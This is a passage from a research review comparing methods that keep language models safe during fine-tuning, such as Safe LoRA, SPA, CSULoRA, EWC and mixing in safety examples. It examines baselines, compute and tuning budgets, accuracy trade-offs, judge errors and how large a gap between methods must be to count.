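A complex protection method is worth using only if it beats the simple alternative of mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data, and some papers never test that alternative. The table shows which protection papers include mixing among their baselines (the methods a paper compares with its own). It also includes Safety Preserving Adaptation (SPA), which this report has not yet described. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose SPA in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*. It scores each weight by its effect on safety and trains only the lowest-scoring tenth.

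| Method | Mixing baseline in its own paper | Other methods in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| CSULoRA | No | Plain LoRA, Safe LoRA, SaLoRA and three other LoRA-based methods |
| SPA | No | Training a random tenth of the weights; RSN-Tune, an earlier method based on "safety neurons" |
| AsFT | Yes, probably with 10 examples | Plain LoRA, Safe LoRA |
| GuardSpace | Yes, with figures identical to AsFT's | Plain LoRA, Safe LoRA, AsFT |
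| SafeAnchor | Yes, 10% BeaverTails | Plain LoRA, EWC, Safe LoRA, SafeGrad |
| LSSF | Yes (VLGuard) | Plain fine-tuning, Lisa |

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues say they compared CSULoRA only with other LoRA-based methods, and they list the absence of refusal training as a limitation. The choice is defensible because CSULoRA corrects a LoRA update after training. It suits someone who has downloaded a finished update and can't go back and mix in refusals, having neither the training data nor any safety examples. The case is weaker for a developer who runs the training and can easily produce refusals.

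Qi, Wu and colleagues don't explain why they left mixing out of the SPA tests. They had safety examples available, because elsewhere in the paper they train base models on two sets of them.

Their score for weight $i$ is

$$\text{ESI}_i = \left|\sigma_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i}\right|,$$

where $S$ is the average probability that a judge model rates the answers to harmful prompts as safe, and $\sigma_i$ estimates how far the weight is likely to move. Choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step with no useful gradient, so they replace each chosen word with a weighted blend of possible words while they compute the score. The harmful prompts come from AdvBench.

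After maths training with SPA, the success rate of HarmBench attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 15.0% to 15.6%. It rose to 26.1% when a random tenth of the weights were trained, and to 24.6% with RSN-Tune. All three models solved about 78% of the maths problems. The random control is useful because it shows that the choice of weights matters, not just their number. But the main results don't include ordinary full fine-tuning or plain LoRA, so they don't show how SPA compares with what most developers would do, let alone with adding safety examples to the training data.

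Other researchers have partly filled this gap by testing Safe LoRA alongside mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data (Alssum and colleagues; Yang and colleagues; Guo, Wu and Yiu). SPPFT and SaLoRA have been tested less in this way.

### Four things to match

Including a mixing baseline isn't enough if one side has an advantage. A fair comparison would match the two approaches on:

- compute, the processing and memory that each method needs, including any preparation;
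- access, meaning which safety examples and which model weights each method can use;
- tuning effort, meaning how many settings the researchers try for each method;
- task score, so that the models being compared for safety do the user's job about equally well.

Compute matters least. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B with LoRA on 5,000 task examples for three epochs, with 16 examples per update, takes about 938 updates. Adding 250 safety examples raises that to about 984, or 5% more. The extra compute may be less than 5%, because refusals are often shorter than task answers.

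The next table sets this beside the other methods. The figures are estimates from arithmetic, not timings.

| Method | Preparation or correction | Extra work during training | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | None | 5% more updates | Negligible |
| EWC | One gradient for each of 250 safety examples | A penalty at each update | Two numbers for each trained weight |
| DER | One run of the aligned model on each of 250 examples | Depends on how many examples it replays per update | About 1.6 GB of logits |
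| A-GEM | None | A second gradient at each update, which roughly doubles the work if the batches are equal | Negligible |
| Safe LoRA | Matrix products equal to training on about 630 tokens | None | The base model's weights |

EWC's Fisher pass needs 250 gradients in total, fewer than the 750 extra gradients that mixing in safety examples requires over three epochs. Storage can be a problem in full fine-tuning, where EWC must keep a Fisher value and an old value for each of 7 billion weights, or about 28 GB at two bytes per number. With LoRA, which trains only a few million numbers, the storage needed is negligible.

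DER stores a score for every possible token at every position. Llama-2's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so 250 refusals of 100 tokens each require about 800 million numbers. A developer could instead keep a copy of the aligned model in memory and recompute the scores.

If Safe LoRA corrects 64 adapted matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, each needs two matrix products of about 137 billion operations, or roughly 18 trillion operations in total. LoRA training takes about four operations per weight for each token, which is 28 billion per token for this model. The whole correction therefore takes as much computation as training on a few short examples.

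The measured overhead of SaLoRA's preparation and PACT's longer training wouldn't keep a developer from using either method if it worked much better. But a difference in the number of training updates could still affect safety, so it was useful that *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* included a control with the same number of updates.

Tuning can take far more compute than any of this. Trying four strengths for EWC's penalty means training the model four times, and so does trying four amounts of safety data. Trying four thresholds for Safe LoRA requires only one training run, followed by four corrections and four rounds of testing. A fair budget would therefore count training runs and tests, not just the number of settings.

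Published comparisons rarely have such a budget. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues ran the methods they compared with CSULoRA at default or recommended settings. They also tried lowering Safe LoRA's threshold from 0.5 to 0.35, which changed very little. A higher threshold was the obvious one to try, because a lower one makes Safe LoRA correct fewer layers and so was unlikely to help a model that still answered 62.1% of harmful requests at 0.5.

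The methods often have unequal access to safety data, and the advantage can go to either side. In Alssum and colleagues' tests, replay had the model's own alignment data. GuardSpace, on the other hand, used far more harmful prompts than the number of safety examples its mixing baseline probably had. Two comparisons would be fairest. In the first, every method could use the same safety examples and the base model's weights. In the second, no method could use safety examples, so mixing would be impossible and the protection methods would be compared with a well-tuned plain fine-tuning run.

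### Safety bought with task performance

A method can restore safety by undoing the fine-tuning, so an ASR means little without a task score beside it. In *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on GSM8K had a harm score (0 to 1, lower is better) of 0.637 with plain fine-tuning and 0.358 with Safe LoRA. The aligned model scored 0.350 before fine-tuning, so Safe LoRA appears to have repaired nearly all the damage. But the model with Safe LoRA solved only 13.5% of the maths problems, compared with 63.3% after plain fine-tuning and 17.0% before it. It was therefore worse on both measures than the aligned model before any fine-tuning.

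On the film-review task in the same experiment, Safe LoRA's harm score was almost as low (0.363), and accuracy was 95.2%, against 97.3% for plain fine-tuning. The trade-off looks much better here because the aligned model already scored 94.0% on film reviews, which left little to learn. A method can discard most of what fine-tuning adds on such an easy task without much effect on the score, so easy tasks understate how much accuracy aggressive protection can sacrifice.

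Marchenko Breneur and colleagues had a related problem. In early tests on summarization and general instruction tasks, which are common in this research, models scored about the same before and after fine-tuning. So they switched to a test of following precise instructions, where training made a visible difference.

They also rank methods by a combined number, the task score multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. For Llama-3.2-3B, this number was 77.8 for CSULoRA, 32.7 for plain LoRA and 30.6 for Safe LoRA. The model with no fine-tuning scored 71.6, better than every method except CSULoRA, so the measure isn't much help to someone who needs the model to learn a task. It is better to set a minimum task score and compare the safety of the models that reach it.

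No experiment that directly compared mixing and parameter protection matched all four conditions. Alssum and colleagues matched the task data and the number of epochs, but not access or, apparently, tuning. Guo, Wu and Yiu used the same safety dataset for SafeAnchor and mixing, though the dataset's answers may have put mixing at a disadvantage. The task scores in both studies were fairly close, which makes the large safety gaps more believable. Still, a well-tuned version of the losing method might have closed some of those gaps.

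### A tuned plain run

The control may also be weaker than it should be. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the damage to safety from fine-tuning on harmless data comes from poor training settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two instruction datasets, varying the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation (adding up gradients over several batches before changing the weights).

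The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench, judged by whether the answer contained a refusal keyword, and a score from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, which tests general instruction following. Mixing used safety data from Bianchi and colleagues.

| Training | Dolly ASR | Dolly MT-Bench | Alpaca ASR | Alpaca MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, initial settings | 16.0% | 4.46 | 18.5% | 4.98 |
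| Plain, best settings | 4.6% | 4.89 | 8.1% | 4.67 |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 14.4% | 3.81 | 18.5% | 4.13 |
| Mixing | 4.8% | 4.30 | 9.8% | 4.97 |
| A-GEM | 0.6% | 3.81 | 2.3% | 4.16 |
| Weight averaging | 2.7% | 4.33 | 3.1% | 5.38 |

On Dolly, better settings alone improved safety as much as mixing did, with ASRs of 4.6% and 4.8% (24 and 25 answers out of 520). If an experiment compares mixing or protection only with a carelessly trained model, its results will attribute to the method safety gains that the developer could have got from better settings alone. Every comparison should therefore include, as a third arm, a well-tuned run that uses neither method.

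Mixing may still be necessary. Kim and colleagues don't describe a similar search for the mixing run, and safety examples might help a well-trained model further. Kim's team also tuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Phi models on Dolly. The attack success rate on AdvBench fell from 63.5% to 13.3% for Qwen and from 49.0% to 18.3% for Phi, so a good deal of damage remained.

The improvement was also smaller on harder attacks, with tuning lowering Llama's ASR on WildJailbreak only from 57.5% to 48.9%. If the researchers chose the best settings partly by their AdvBench results, the AdvBench figure would overstate the benefit of tuning, and the WildJailbreak figure would be more reliable. Tuning also made Llama less useful, since the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts it handled well fell from 80.5% to 74.8%.

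Kim and colleagues propose that settings matter so much because safety suffers after a smaller change in the weights than general ability does. When they added random noise to the original model's weights, safety disappeared at a noise level where general ability was only slowly declining. Large, erratic updates may therefore move the weights out of the safe region even when smaller, steadier updates would have produced an equally good model. This explanation resembles the narrow basin that Yang and colleagues described, but it leads to a less demanding remedy.

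The equal penalty on all weights did badly on both measures, which fits Kirkpatrick and colleagues' early finding that such a penalty restricts learning too much. This result is not evidence against methods that select particular weights. A-GEM, which uses safety examples to decide what to restrict, was the safest method in the table but one of the worst on MT-Bench, so I would read its result as a different trade-off rather than an overall improvement.

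Weight averaging is the researchers' own method. It keeps a running average of the weights,

$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t,$$

and is meant to hold the model near its original state without any safety data. The results are good, but the formula doesn't explain them. With $\eta = 0.25$, the value in the paper's test of different strengths, the original weights' share of the average is $0.25^t$, or about 0.1% after five updates. The average would then be almost identical to the latest weights. Perhaps the code keeps more of the original model than the formula does.

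### Safe LoRA at measured accuracy

Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose settings the way a developer would, by performance on the task. They tried four LoRA configurations for five epochs each, which gave 20 saved versions, or checkpoints, of each model on each task. They selected the most accurate checkpoint for plain LoRA, and both the most accurate and the safest for Safe LoRA.

The table shows the results for GSM8K. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of answers to 1,840 harmful prompts that Llama Guard 3 rated unsafe, both in percent.

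| Version | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 9.7 / 9.4 | 45.9 / 5.1 | 57.7 / 27.0 | 44.4 / 6.8 |
| Plain LoRA, most accurate | 35.8 / 11.2 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 76.8 / 7.0 |
| Safe LoRA, most accurate | 32.7 / 7.2 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 81.6 / 5.9 |
| Safe LoRA, safest | 31.1 / 5.7 | 49.7 / 2.5 | 78.1 / 6.6 | 71.0 / 5.1 |

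On Llama-3.1-8B, Safe LoRA could look excellent or nearly useless depending on which checkpoint a paper reported. The safest checkpoint kept less than a fifth of the accuracy that plain LoRA had gained. The most accurate one kept nearly all of it and gave only slightly more unsafe answers.

The comparison is uneven because Safe LoRA's "safest" checkpoint was selected for low harm and plain LoRA's checkpoint was not. It is fairer to compare the two checkpoints chosen for accuracy. Across four models and four tasks, Safe LoRA had a lower unsafe rate than plain LoRA in 11 of 16 cases, and lower accuracy in 11 of 16.

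Safe LoRA sometimes did worse than plain LoRA on both safety and accuracy. After training on science questions with written reasoning, Qwen-3-8B gave 5.7% unsafe answers with plain LoRA and 9.7% with Safe LoRA, which also had slightly lower accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same task, the rates were 3.6% and 6.7%. The study didn't test mixing safety examples into the training data, so its results can't be used to rank the two approaches. They do show that a method with strong published results may do little for a competently trained model.

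The judge made the comparison unfair in a different way. After multiple-choice training, Qwen-3-4B had an unsafe rate of 48.7% with plain LoRA and 5.8% with the most accurate version of Safe LoRA. Single-letter answers had inflated the plain LoRA rate. Safe LoRA left the model better able to write sentences, which is a benefit, but not all of the 43-point difference should be counted as safety.

The judge made the same mistake after true-or-false training. One model answered "FALSE" to a request for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, and the judge rated the reply unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity (how improbable a separate language model finds a text) whenever researchers measure safety, because very high perplexity can mean the answers are nonsense. Spending a few minutes reading twenty answers would also reveal the problem.

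Even when a model's answers are coherent, the choice of safety test can reverse a conclusion. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers much less often than before on SORRY-Bench, but more often on a set of clearly malicious requests from BeaverTails.

The point at which training stops also affects the comparison. In this study, unsafe answers generally rose in the first epoch or two and then declined, while accuracy kept improving. A comparison that stopped after one epoch would have overstated the damage a developer needs to repair. Fraser and colleagues found no such recovery over five epochs with a learning rate ten times lower. Matching the number of epochs is therefore a poor substitute for matching task scores.

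### How large a gap must be

Chance enters at two points, when researchers pick the test prompts and when they train the model. For the prompts, suppose two models answer shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of $n$ harmful requests. A gap between them is unlikely to be due to the sample of prompts if it is larger than about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

When two models' rates are both near 10%, the margin of error on the difference between them is 3.7 points with 500 prompts and 5.3 points with 250. The true margin tends to be somewhat smaller because both models usually get the same prompts.

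Fine-tuning the same model with different random seeds also changes its score. Across five seeds, Fraser and colleagues found a spread of up to nine points, for Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on Dolly. If scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. Repeated tests of one fine-tuned model gave different results when text generation involved some randomness, and the fine-tuned models varied more than the originals. The researchers note that a single run could have led to a different conclusion about whether randomness in generation makes a model less safe.

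If the score has a standard deviation of $s$ across seeds, two methods with $k$ runs each should differ by more than about $2.8s/\sqrt{k}$ before we believe the gap. The next table gives this threshold for the worst case from Fraser and colleagues and for a steadier case with $s = 2$, which is about the largest standard deviation in the replay runs on Mistral and Llama.

| Variation across seeds | One run each | Three runs each | Five runs each |
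|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 2$ points | 5.5 points | 3.2 points | 2.5 points |
| $s = 3.9$ points | 10.8 points | 6.2 points | 4.8 points |

These are rough guides, because an estimate of $s$ from a few seeds is uncertain and rates close to zero vary less. As a working rule, a gap of less than 5 points between two single runs shouldn't count as evidence of a real difference, and a gap of more than about 11 points probably should. A gap between 5 and 11 points needs more seeds.

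By this rule, AsFT's lead of two points or less over mixing on Qwen-2 and Gemma-2 is too small to pass. Its 12.8-point lead on news topics with Llama-2 passes, though chance was not the main doubt about that result. Mixing's leads over Safe LoRA in Alssum and colleagues' tests also pass easily, at 18.6 points on maths, 28.3 on programming and 66.0 on film reviews. More seeds would not change which method did better in those comparisons, but a different threshold for Safe LoRA might.

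### SafeTuneBed

A shared test would remove many of these problems. In *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) counted 24 methods from the previous year for keeping models safe during fine-tuning. More than 60% of them had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other method used. They built a toolkit to try to fix this.

SafeTuneBed standardizes the fine-tuning data, the programming interface for all methods, and the tests for finished models. Its seven fine-tuning tasks range from film reviews to database queries and come in versions with different amounts of harmful data. It stores settings in a readable file so that others can repeat the run. The tests are AdvBench and a set of policy violations for safety, and MMLU and MT-Bench for general ability.

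The 2025 paper doesn't compare mixing with parameter protection. Its demonstration covers plain LoRA, Lisa, Safe LoRA and Vaccine, which changes the original safety training. Lisa is the closest of these to ordinary mixing, which the demonstration doesn't include. The written results give figures for LoRA, Lisa and Vaccine, but not for Safe LoRA.

In those figures, Lisa's ASR surprisingly went as high as 39% with harmless data, while plain LoRA and Vaccine had ASRs between 12% and 25%. The order reversed with 30% harmful data on Alpaca, where Lisa had an ASR of 18.6% and the other two each had 38.5%. The harmless-data result conflicts with that of Alssum and colleagues, who found Lisa extremely safe on harmless maths data. Part of the disagreement could be because the two groups started from different models, or because SafeTuneBed's keyword judge counts any answer without a refusal phrase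 as a successful attack.

Using the toolkit wouldn't by itself make a comparison fair. Each method has preset values for each task, mostly taken from earlier papers, and a preset that suits one method may put another at a disadvantage. Training schedules also differ widely, from one epoch on Alpaca to 50 on GSM8K. The listed tests don't measure over-refusal, so a method that refused every dangerous-looking request would not be directly penalized.

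Compute is not much of an obstacle to adding ordinary mixing to the comparison, which would mostly mean adding a data file. Hossain and colleagues ran all their experiments, over seven tasks and three levels of harmful data, in about 200 hours on a single GPU.
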